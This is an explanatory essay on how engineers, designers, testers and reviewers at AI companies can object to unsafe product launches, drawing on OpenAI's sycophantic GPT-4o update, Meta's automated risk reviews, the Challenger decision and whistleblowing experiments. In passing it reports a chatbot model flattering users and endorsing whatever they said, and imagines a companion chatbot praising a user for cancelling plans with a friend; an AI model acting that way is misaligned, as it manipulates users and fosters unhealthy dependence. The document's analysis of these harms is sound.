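# Mid-level practitioners as a check on unsafe AI deployment inside companies

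## How an AI feature gets released and where staff can object

Most companies that make AI products give the final say on release to someone above the people who work on the product. A mid-level practitioner is an employee who builds, designs, tests, reviews or manages an AI product but does not have that final say. The deployment decision is the choice to release, delay, alter, restrict or withdraw a product or feature. Practitioners work on a product for weeks or months and come to know its faults, so they often see a problem before executives or the public do. Whether an objection changes what the company releases depends a good deal on when it is raised and on what happens if nobody objects.

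An invented feature makes the process easier to follow. Suppose a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot wants to add a companion mode, in which the bot takes a name, remembers the user's troubles and asks after them the next day. Job titles vary, and in a small company one person may hold three of them, but knowledge and authority usually split roughly like this:

| Role | Usually knows | Can decide |
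| --- | --- | --- |
| Product manager | Usage figures, deadlines, what executives want | Scope, priorities, which fixes get time before launch |
| Designer | How the feature should feel and what keeps people talking | Tone, default settings, warnings, unless the product manager overrules |
| Engineer | The training recipe or the supplier's model, and its known faults | How to build it; small repairs |
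| Tester | What the bot does in actual conversations | What to try and what to write down; seldom whether the result counts |
| Reviewer | Company policy, the law, earlier incidents | Approval or conditions, if the review is binding |
| Executive | Revenue, competitors, a summary of everything else | Release |

### From proposal to monitoring

The product manager usually writes the proposal, often with an executive's target in mind. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned all OpenAI staff about competitive pressure and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The product manager decides which features to pursue to meet such a target. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers,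 designers and ethics specialists tend to see the product manager as the decision-maker, although product managers themselves often see the decision as made by people above them.

Someone elsewhere in the company may already know what goes wrong with AI companions. In 2020 OpenAI staff argued in memos and on Slack about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's model to let people create chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tried the model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." The invented company might have a similar memo that the product manager has never read. An objection takes the least work to act on at this stage, because nobody has built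 anything yet, but the objector also has the least evidence.

The designer then turns the proposal into behaviour, deciding whether the bot says it missed the user, drags out a goodbye, or suggests a break after two hours. The designer knows which of these choices are meant to bring people back, and the engineer knows which are feasible. If the team invites a reviewer this early, the reviewer can get a warning added with very little work, though the product manager can still cut it.

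OpenAI's safety researchers considered a break reminder of this kind after a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But the safety researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the idea stalled for months, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a fuller text of the same investigation reposted by the MIT Media Lab.

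What the engineer knows at the next step depends on whether the company trains its own model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence for ChatGPT updates. Engineers take a base model, fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers, then run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of those signals shape the model's personality. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, the engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but may together have tipped the model into sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing whatever they said). An engineer who fully understood one of those changes could therefore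 have seen no reason to object to it.

When a company builds on another firm's model, its engineers cannot inspect the training, and they may not test much either. In interviews for *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026), eight engineers explained how they judged whether an AI application was good enough to release. Those without a machine-learning background often skipped systematic evaluation, checked the product by hand, and then relied on usage metrics and complaints. The sample is small, but a team that works this way has no separate tester, and the designer and product manager find out how companion mode behaves at about the same time as users do.

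When a company tests a feature, the influence of its testers depends largely on which results can block a launch. OpenAI listed automated evaluations of ability and personality, hands-on sessions with experienced staff (informally "vibe checks"), safety evaluations, and A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Before the April update, only the safety evaluations formally blocked a launch, and they dealt mostly with malicious users. Under those rules, a tester who found that companion mode would help someone build a weapon could stop the launch, but one who found it clingy could only offer an opinion. Something similar happened in April, when some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, the A/B users liked the update, and OpenAI released it. The company later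 called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good.

Reviewers act at a review gate, a step that a product must pass before launch. Those with sign-off authority can approve the release or withhold approval, while others can only advise. Large companies have standing review bodies, whose powers vary widely. In most of them, the reviewer knows the product mainly through the team's description, so the product manager has considerable latitude in how to present it. For example, the product manager could describe companion mode as a new product or as a new setting for the bot's tone.

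A team's answers on a launch checklist can determine whether a person reviews the launch. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, an older account of a process built around technical reliability, describes up to 70 launches a week, with sign-off by specialist engineers and automatic approval for common cases. Each checklist question should ideally trace back to an earlier launch disaster, and at one time adding a question required a vice president's approval. These rules keep the checklist short, but they also mean that it has no question about a new kind of harm until after that harm has happened. Google's engineers kept the process light because teams in a hurry tend to sidestep steps they consider burdensome.

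After an executive approves a feature, the company seldom releases it to everyone at once. OpenAI offered its GPT-6 Astra model first to a limited set of organisations, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A staged launch gives testers and engineers their first evidence from real use, and it lets the product manager decide at each stage whether to widen access. This works for faults that appear quickly, but emotional dependence probably takes longer to appear than most launch stages last.

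The remaining step is monitoring, where staff find what they have decided to look for. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not psychological distress. One of the first signs of trouble was a series of strange emails to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI sampled conversations after August 2025, 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. That is about 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users, but a tester could talk to the bot for months without seeing the pattern.

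Rolling back a companion mode also does some harm. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study which found that some users grieve when an AI companion's personality changes. The option to roll back is therefore a weaker argument for launching this feature than for launching a new search box.

### What a practitioner can do, and what can follow

Say the tester finds that companion mode, when a user mentions cancelling dinner with a friend to keep chatting, tells the user how happy that makes it. Seven responses are open to the tester and to colleagues who hear about it:

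- Fix it. The engineer adjusts the training or the designer rewrites the instructions. Nobody above them need ever know.
- Block it, by withholding sign-off or failing the product on a binding test. Only people who control a gate have this option.
- Escalate: take the concern to someone with more authority inside the company. The message can stop at any layer on the way up.
- Refuse, which means declining a piece of work on ethical or safety grounds, alone or with others. The company may simply give the work to someone else.
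- Leave the company, with or without an explanation.
- Report outside, to a regulator, legislator or journalist. This is external whistleblowing.
- Ship quietly. The product goes out although someone involved had a concern that was never formally raised or recorded.

People combine these, and the categories overlap. The testers' doubts about the April 2025 update reached the people making the decision, so it was not quiet shipping. The break reminder is harder to place, because the researchers suggested it but then did not press for it.

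The product itself can be stopped, delayed, altered before launch, reversed after launch, or released unchanged. Four of these five outcomes occurred at OpenAI within about eighteen months. The company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, which stopped at least that version, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported in September 2026. It had planned an October debut, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI delayed the earlier GPT-6 Astra for extra safety testing and altered it by giving only a small group of trusted testers its strongest cybersecurity abilities. It reversed the GPT-4o update, finishing the rollout on a Friday and beginning a full rollback on the Monday.

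The scale measures what happened to the product, not who caused it. The GPT-4o testers objected before launch, but nothing changed. OpenAI reversed the update after users complained, so the testers don't deserve credit for the reversal. The reversal was also only partial, since Altman later described the last couple of updates, which included the version OpenAI had restored, as too sycophantic.

### Ship by default, hold by default

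Two companies can follow the same release steps but differ in what happens when nobody acts. In a ship-by-default process, the product launches on schedule unless someone successfully objects. In a hold-by-default process, it waits until someone approves it. If the reviewer of companion mode is ill during launch week, the feature still launches under the first process but waits under the second.

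Meta moved a long way from the second arrangement towards the first. For years, its product teams could not release updates to billions of users until risk assessors had approved them. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) uses internal documents to describe a newer process, in which a team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The system lists risks and requirements, and the team itself verifies that it has met them. Humans still review some projects, including those with new risks, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides when to use it. According to the documents, up to 90% of risk assessments are automated under this process.

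Meta answered that it automates only low-risk decisions, uses human expertise for novel and complex ones, and audits the automated results. The documents also showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Some checks remain before launch, so the process is not purely ship-by-default. But launches that used to wait for a reviewer's approval now go ahead unless the reviewer notices them and steps in. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not evaluate them mainly on privacy.

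The lighter process is defensible. A reviewer who must approve everything may approve without reading, and Google's experience with engineers dodging burdensome steps suggests that staff can bypass a strict approval step.

The burden of proof in a formal hold can also be reversed in a single evening. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning because cold might keep the rubber O-rings from sealing the rocket joints. NASA's rules required contractors to certify in writing that their part was ready, which is hold-by-default. NASA managers attacked the recommendation, Thiokol's managers withdrew it over their engineers' objections, and the shuttle was lost with its crew of seven. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, explained the change of mind to the Presidential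 Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident by saying, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Normally Thiokol had to prove that it was ready, and Lund did not notice the switch until days later.

The engineers could not have met that standard. When someone on the call asked Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he had no figures, though he had been trying to get the data since October. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, said that proving the seals would fail was impossible in any case, because five of them did not fail. A tester who has to prove that companion mode will hurt someone is in much the same position, because most of the proof would come from releasing it.

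The Presidential Commission found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to that night's teleconference. A reviewer's absence delays the launch if their approval is required, but counts as consent if only an objection can stop it.

Both defaults can apply to the same release. OpenAI's April 2025 update had to pass the safety evaluations before it could go out, but people who worried about its personality had to make the case against releasing it.

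### Why the known cases mislead

Known cases of staff dissent are a poor guide to how often it works, because failures and successes do not become public at the same rate. A failed objection may come to light in a lawsuit or through an angry former employee. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees when the company faced five wrongful-death suits. When an objection succeeds, people outside the company often never see the feature.

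As an example with invented numbers, suppose staff raise 1,000 objections, of which 400 succeed and 600 fail. If 2% of the successes and 10% of the failures become public, there are 8 visible successes and 60 visible failures. Successes then make up about 12% of visible cases, although the true share is 40%.

In general, the visible odds of success equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two publicity rates. Here that is 40:60 times one fifth, or 2:15. More reporting helps only if it changes the ratio. If journalists uncovered twice as many cases of both kinds, the visible share of successes would still be 12%. Nobody knows the real publicity rates, so nobody can correct the count. Failed objections are also more likely to surface when somebody got hurt, which makes objectors look right more often than they may have been. The count also omits features that were released without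 anyone objecting.

When companies publicise their own restraint, dissent can seem to work more often than it does. Suppose it succeeds in 40 cases out of 100. If announcements raised the share of successes that become public from 2% to 20%, and the share of failures stayed at 10%, the public would see 8 successes and 6 failures, a success rate of 57%. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that OpenAI itself took the news of the slowdown to a reporter. Companies have reasons besides candour to do this, since warning that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" is also a way to tell customers how strong the model is. Executives may also have made such a decision without any pressure from staff, and counting it as a success for dissent would then inflate the success rate further.

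## Why people who see a problem speak up or stay silent: theory and experiments

Theories of behaviour in organisations suggest why staff might keep quiet about a problem. Public cases cannot show how often they do, but researchers can count the people who say nothing in an experiment. The main theories are decades older than today's AI products, so applying them to an AI launch takes some inference.

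### Leaving, objecting and keeping quiet

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what customers and members do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or complain to try to change things ("voice"). People can leave without anyone's agreement, but complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing. When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. But managers take a complaint more seriously if they believe the complainer might leave. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work.

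On this theory, managers should listen more to an engineer whom three rival companies want to hire than to a tester on a short contract. A company that has just lost its most worried staff should also face fewer objections at its next launch, whether or not the product is safer.

Hirschman added that an organization can still harm people after they leave it. A safety researcher who resigns from an AI company can still be affected by its products, which is a reason to stay and argue. Hirschman saw the danger of this reasoning in officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections they could predict and therefore discount. Responsible-AI staff, whose job is to find and reduce harms from a company's AI products, run a similar risk if they object at every launch.

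Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, in *Organizational Silence* (2000), tried to explain why, in some companies, most employees know about a problem but nobody tells the people at the top. They traced the silence largely to managers. Managers who fear negative feedback, and who assume that employees are self-interested and that disagreement is unhealthy, tend to centralise decisions and build few channels for bad news. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is pointless, dangerous or both. If this is right, silence should depend more on the company than on the employee's personality, and an executive's invitation to raise concerns should do little if employees remember that the last person who accepted one suffered for it. The sense of futility is common but far from universal. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 61% of 123 practitioners who knew of ethical issues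 in their software felt that their opinions on such issues were valued.

### Shared responsibility and accepted faults

Diffused responsibility is the tendency to act less when one thinks others are responsible. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students in separate rooms were talking over an intercom when they heard one of the group apparently have a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% when they believed one other person was listening, and to 31% when they believed there were four. The students who did nothing were often visibly upset, so indifference does not explain their inaction.

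At an AI launch, the lawyer, the policy reviewer and the safety tester may each see the same fault and assume that another has raised it. Darley and Latané's result suggests that naming one responsible person could work better than adding approvers.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave less weight than most accounts of the disaster do to the pressure of the evening before launch. Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, judged that there was a margin of safety, and accepted the damage. Later flights came back with worse damage, and each safe return widened the range that engineers considered normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it happened while the people involved mostly followed their own rules.

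Suppose a company releases three versions of a chatbot, each slightly clingier than the last, and no obvious disaster follows. By the fourth version, a tester may no longer consider clinginess a fault. Protection from retaliation (punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or exclusion from work) will not help in that case, because the tester has no concern to raise.

### A model of speaking up

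Some researchers treat whistleblowers as people who calculate the personal costs and benefits of reporting, as Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, note. The simplest version of that calculation has four quantities. A tester speaks up if the chance of success times the harm averted exceeds the chance of retaliation times its cost to her. With invented numbers in arbitrary units:

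| | Expected harm averted | Expected cost to her | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 5% × 100 = 5 | 40% × 20 = 8 | Stays silent |
| With four co-signers | 25% × 100 = 25 | 10% × 20 = 2 | Speaks |

Alone, she keeps quiet even though the harm to users is five times as large as the worst that could happen to her. The co-signers make her more persuasive and harder to punish, and in this example either change would be enough for her to speak up. The comparison would be 5 against 2 if they only reduced her risk, and 25 against 8 if they only improved her chances.

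In the model, she gives harm to strangers the same weight as harm to herself, which few people do. To speak up alone, she would have to weigh the users' harm at more than 1.6 times her own. With co-signers, a weight of just over 0.08 is enough, so she would need only ordinary concern for other people.

She still has to find the co-signers, and she is alone when she approaches the first one. There is also a free-rider problem, because the 25% is the whole group's chance of success. If the other four would sign anyway and have a 24% chance without her, her signature adds only one percentage point. That is a gain of 1 against a loss of 2, so she does better to let them sign without her. If all five reason this way, nobody writes the letter.

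The same problem affects review panels. Suppose each of five reviewers objects to a real fault with probability 0.2, because each expects the others to be careful. All five let the fault through about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the panel catches it about 67% of the time. One accountable reviewer who objects with probability 0.8 catches it 80% of the time. To match that, each of the five would need to object with probability of about 0.28. The 67% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same misleading summary from the product manager, the panel's catch rate could fall towards 20%.

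These numbers assume that individual effort falls steeply as reviewers are added, but Darley and Latané found a smaller drop. If five listeners each act with probability 0.31, the chance that at least one acts is 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a listener alone. At that rate the additional reviewers would waste money but wouldn't make the launch more dangerous. The size of the drop in AI reviews is uncertain, and *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) lists the effect of bystander numbers among the questions that whistleblowing researchers have neglected.

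Some experimental evidence suggests that programmers are more willing to correct bias in AI when they feel responsible for it. In *‘It wasn’t me’*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) randomly assigned 263 programmers in the United States to read either that leading experts consider AI bias a job for specialised teams, companies and governments, or that programmers share the responsibility. Those told they share the responsibility averaged 5.36 on a seven-point scale of intention to correct bias, compared with 4.72 for the others. The difference is 0.39 standard deviations (d = 0.39), which researchers usually regard as small to medium.

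The effect came mainly from programmers who were relatively comfortable with inequality between social groups. The others intended to correct bias whichever text they read. So a company that tells its engineers to leave ethics to another team may lose the help of those who need encouragement to correct bias. But every group in the experiment read a text, so it is unclear whether one text raised intentions or the other lowered them. The answer each text favoured was also fairly obvious.

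### Colleagues in the room

A laboratory study by Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, bears more directly on the co-signers. An experimenter told students at the University of Palermo that his earlier research on sensory deprivation had caused anxiety, depression and hallucinations, and that he had stopped some participants from leaving. He now wanted to repeat it for 72 hours. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic message to recruit others, without mentioning the dangers. The study had 600 participants, 100 in each of six conditions:

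| Condition | Share refusing |
| --- | --- |
| Read a description and predicted their own behaviour | 86% |
| Sat with two other students who refused | 76% |
| Would also have to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Had just refused a different unethical request | 42% |
| Heard that earlier students had refused | 26% |
| Faced the request alone | 21% |

Two dissenting peers raised refusals from 21% to 76%. News of absent dissenters raised them only to 26%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Two colleagues who object in the launch meeting may therefore help the tester of companion mode more than a list of people who objected in another office.

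Two of the students who refused said afterwards that they would have written the message if the others had not objected. Users benefit from a refusal whatever the motive, but peers can also lead people to comply. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo cite two versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. In one, 90% of participants rebelled after watching others rebel, and in the other, 92% obeyed to the end after watching someone else do so. In a launch meeting, the first two speakers could silence a doubter just as effectively if they are keen to ship.

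The cost-benefit model also has trouble explaining how students acted when deciding alone. The experimenter had paid everyone €4 at the start, and refusing carried no financial penalty. Fear of retaliation should have been close to zero, yet 79% complied. Deference or embarrassment may have held them back, or they may have thought they were helping a pleasant researcher, as Bocchiaro and Zimbardo acknowledge. A company that removes every threat of punishment should still expect a good deal of silence. However, the prospect of tedious meetings nearly tripled refusals.

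An easy reporting channel did not lead most people to speak up either. In an earlier version of the experiment with Dutch students, 77% complied. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe a postbox on the laboratory wall for complaints to the ethics committee, but only 9.4% of the students used it, according to Dungan and colleagues.

Obedience depends on the task. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), the experimenter told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person who kept failing at a task. Only 30% followed the orders to the end. One possible reason is that the insults had an identifiable victim, whereas the sensory deprivation study would harm people the student had not met. Users of a future chatbot feature are likewise people the practitioner has not met.

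### When a salary is at stake

The gap between 86% and 21% is a reason to be cautious about any study that asks people what they would do. Fischer and Gollwitzer compared two studies of each main type and found whistleblowing rates above 60% when participants imagined a scenario, but below 40% when they had to act in a laboratory or pay for reporting in an economic game. The studies involved different kinds of wrongdoing, so the comparison is rough.

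The games come closest to attaching a financial cost to speaking up. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe one in which a manager can break the law and take money from members of the public for the firm. An employee can blow the whistle, but loses money by doing so, and the public gets nothing back. But the participant risks only part of a fee for an afternoon's work. An engineer may risk a salary, unvested shares and sometimes a visa, which no ethics board would let a researcher threaten.

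Vignettes also leave out much of the doubt that practitioners face. They usually tell the participant that something wrong has happened, while a tester before a launch may have a dozen strange conversations with the model and a colleague who says they are flukes. Participants also answer within minutes, but a tester can put off raising the problem for weeks.

Reporting rates may be higher in real workplaces than in the laboratory, because employees may know more and care more than students do. Dungan and colleagues analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Of those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, about half (1,764) said they had told someone with the power to act, 1,312 said they had told nobody, and 601 said they had told only friends, family, colleagues or an unspecified person. The answers are self-reports, and federal employees have stronger job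 protection than most people at AI companies.

The largest gap in these experiments is what happens after someone speaks up. No experiment in this section includes an executive who hears an objection and then decides whether to release a product. Researchers have learned something about who objects and what people stand to lose by speaking up, but the chance of success in the model, 5% or 25% in the example, is still a guess.

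### Loyalty to whom

Personal values also influence the decision. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked 142 online workers to write a short essay on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. The workers then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The fairness group averaged 4.98 out of 7 and the loyalty group 4.47 (d = 0.47). In a repeat with 151 people, the researchers presented the essay as a separate study to make its purpose harder to guess. The effect was somewhat smaller (d = 0.36).

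The essays had a clear effect when the offender was a friend or relative and almost none when the offender was a stranger. Members of a product team fall somewhere between these groups, and a tester who objects to companion mode may spoil months of work by people she has lunch with.

Waytz and colleagues also tried to measure behaviour. They showed 157 workers some careless typing, supposedly by the previous participant, and asked whether that person had broken the rules and should be barred from future studies. Workers who had written about fairness were harsher (d = 0.37). Fischer and Gollwitzer object that careless typing is too mild to count as wrongdoing, and that the questions measure willingness to punish a peer more than they measure whistleblowing. This seems right, and the offender also had no power over the participant, unlike an executive who wants to release a product.

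In the federal survey, which is less artificial, Dungan and colleagues found that concern for people outside the organisation was associated with reporting, and loyalty to the organisation with silence, even after accounting for organisational and situational factors. Organisational factors, such as whether an agency taught its staff how to report, were somewhat less strongly associated with the decision to report. But only organisational factors predicted whether people used an internal or an external channel. This suggests that employers may have more influence over where people report a concern than over whether they report it.

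The survey result fits poorly with Morrison and Milliken's view that management is largely responsible for silence. The survey can't settle the disagreement, partly because people who have reported wrongdoing may later remember caring more about it than they did. Federal agencies also share many employment rules, which leaves less room for differences between employers to appear. Outsiders tend to agree with Morrison and Milliken. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a follow-up in which 150 workers expected organisational factors to matter much more than they did in the survey.

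Loyalty can be a reason to speak up as well as to stay silent. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) treat whistleblowing partly as a choice between loyalty to a narrow group, such as the team, and loyalty to a wider one that includes the people the team affects. At an AI company that says it exists to benefit humanity, the product manager who wants to launch and the tester who wants to wait can both feel loyal to the mission.

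### Codes, training and reminders

Companies and professional bodies often respond to silence by telling people what their duties are. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most adapted from real ones. About half the participants saw the code and were told it was the backbone of their imaginary company. The rest were told only that the company had strong ethical standards. They found no statistically significant difference between the two conditions on any dilemma, among either students or developers.

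In one dilemma, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, a manager suggests software that detects regulators' tests and hides the fact that a device breaks legal limits. Among the professional developers, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics said they would start building the software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it. Overall, 40% said they would start, in a questionnaire where refusing had no consequences.

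The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. With groups of 49 and 56, it could reliably detect an effect only if the code changed roughly a quarter of the answers. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general statement of principle.

Knowing about a real scandal may influence people's decisions more than reading a code of ethics. In a study by McNamara and colleagues, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen emissions case would have built the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the researchers did not control which students knew about the case, and students who follow such news may already be more cautious.

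Evidence for ethics teaching has a similar weakness. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, Cech and Finelli (2022) asked 120 employed engineers to imagine that their boss was falsifying data about a phone camera. Engineers who recalled undergraduate training in public-welfare duties agreed less that the issue was irrelevant to their work, by 0.86 points on a five-point scale. They also agreed about half a point less that reporting was outside their comfort zone and that colleagues might respect them less for it, but those two differences could be due to chance. Only 19% of the sample, about 23 people, recalled such training. The researchers didn't assign the training, so the results may partly reflect that engineers who care about public welfare remember the lectures better.

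They did randomise the subject of the false data. Engineers felt 0.64 points less comfortable reporting a boss who lied about compliance with disability law than one who lied about toxic materials, and less comfortable still, by 0.97 points, when the lie concerned sexual harassment. A company whose staff often report one kind of fault should therefore not assume that they would report another as readily. On average, the engineers also leaned towards agreeing that this sort of thing "happens all the time in organizations", an attitude that makes it easier for people to gradually accept faults, as Vaughan described.

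Two experiments used AI to help people notice problems. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), participants discussed the ethics of technology designs in groups that included AI agents playing roles. Their awareness of ethical issues rose in nearly every case (a rank-biserial correlation of 0.99, where 1 means that every change was upward), but their reasoning about consequences improved less. The study compared the same people before and after a session on ethics, and they could probably guess which answers the researchers hoped for. *PerspectiveCoach* (2026) guided 18 professional front-end developers through the concerns of marginalised users, particularly about gendered harm, to see whether this deepened their reflection on design decisions. Such exercises might counter the normalisation of deviance, since people have to notice a fault before they can object to it, but neither experiment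 gave participants a release to oppose.

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) went further and examined what engineers built. About 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them participants in a university bootcamp, wrote algorithms to predict people's mathematical ability from their job applications. The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One group received representative training data, and the other three received data that left out some kinds of people. Of those three, one received only the data, another also received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the third received the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the flaw.

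Better data reduced bias most clearly. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. These engineers had full control of their code and nobody to persuade, so fear of a manager cannot explain why so many left the fault in place.

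## What engineers, designers and ethics staff say in interviews

The experiments did not include the manager who hears an objection and decides what to do about it. Interviews describe that manager's response, though only as the objector remembers it. They cannot show how often objections work, but they show what people tried, what answer they got and how they suffered for it.

### From a bug to the company's purpose

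For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on. They recruited through Twitter, programming forums, the Stack Overflow blog and a developer meetup, and collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022. Twenty-one respondents also gave interviews. The most common concerns were military use (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The study was not limited to AI, although most interviewees were building "smart" machines of some kind. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time. Most of the others were contractors or worked for non-technology companies or firms that sell to other businesses.

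Widder and colleagues sorted the concerns by how much of the company's plans they called into question:

| Scope | Example | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bug | An error in a safety simulation for construction cranes | Correcting the error |
| A feature | Tracking where employees are at all times | Changing or dropping the feature |
| A whole product | A model that finds customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | Cancelling the product or changing it drastically |
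| The company's purpose | Payday lending | Closing the business |

Concerns about a feature or a whole product were harder to resolve than concerns about a technical error. An engineer who reports an error in a crane simulation is helping the company do what it already meant to do. Objecting to a feature means telling the manager or client who requested it that they asked for the wrong thing. When the concern is about a whole product, better engineering may not help, since improving the debt model would only make it better at finding people who will borrow too much. The engineer at the payday lender didn't object to his own work on preventing fraud, but he did object to the business. He thought that if he gave the founders an ultimatum, they would answer, "Alright, leave, I guess."

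Narrow concerns sometimes failed too. The engineer who reported the crane error got an enthusiastic response and a big investigation, which traced the fault to data entry, but several well-known crane accidents had happened recently and everybody was "super on edge." On another job, the same engineer objected to a feature that rounded down properties' GPS coordinates when checking whether they qualified for insurance. Rounding could put a house on the wrong side of a boundary and leave its owner without flood cover. He suggested adding a third answer, besides yes and no, for properties so close to the boundary that someone should check them. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he quit.

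The same person raised both concerns, and both were narrow. The most likely reason the outcomes differed is that a crane accident would have embarrassed the company, while homeowners wrongly refused insurance would probably never learn why.

### Persuading a manager

An engineer on a workplace compliance app got a better hearing, but his manager still rejected his proposal. The manager wanted the app to show where people were at all times, and the engineer pointed out that most of them had installed it on their personal phones. He proposed a geofence, which would switch off tracking whenever someone left the work site. The manager agreed that the company could not monitor people's comings and goings, but he said the geofence was too much work and refused to sign off on it.

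A machine-learning researcher made his case on staffing instead. His project was facial identification, which works out who is in a picture, and he could not think of a use for it that was free of ethical problems. He told his managers about bias and surveillance, but his argument for switching to facial verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person, was that the team was short of people and verification would be easier to build. The project made the switch, which was a larger change than the geofence.

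The third approach was an ultimatum. An engineer working on hospital software believed that a rushed update would endanger patients, and he told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he was not going to do it. Management then reassessed whether the update was necessary, which may have delayed it.

In the hospital case the engineer risked his own job, while in the insurance case the manager made the threat. Another interviewee said that an ultimatum's effect depends on the person's leverage, and that managers take more notice when they might lose a large group. This fits Hirschman's argument that a complaint is more persuasive when the person making it could leave. But the hospital engineer was also talking about patients' lives, and four episodes are too few to separate the effect of a strong threat from the effect of a serious harm.

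Several engineers found it easier to object when they trusted their managers, but others said a friendly boss made it harder. The facial-recognition researcher said remote work had made objecting easier for him, because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

### Bad work, new projects and resignation

Some engineers resisted secretly instead of voicing their objections. One, whose employer wanted a system to get past spam filters, deliberately built it badly. Another pretended to have finished a task. Widder and colleagues class this as refusal, and it may well make a harmful product less effective. But the company learns only that an engineer is slow, so it has no reason to reconsider the release. The tactic would also be dangerous in hospital software, for example, where a secretly bad component could hurt the people the engineer wanted to protect.

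One engineer who moved to other work said, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." He said he could move because of his seniority and the number of other projects available, and a junior tester at a small company has neither.

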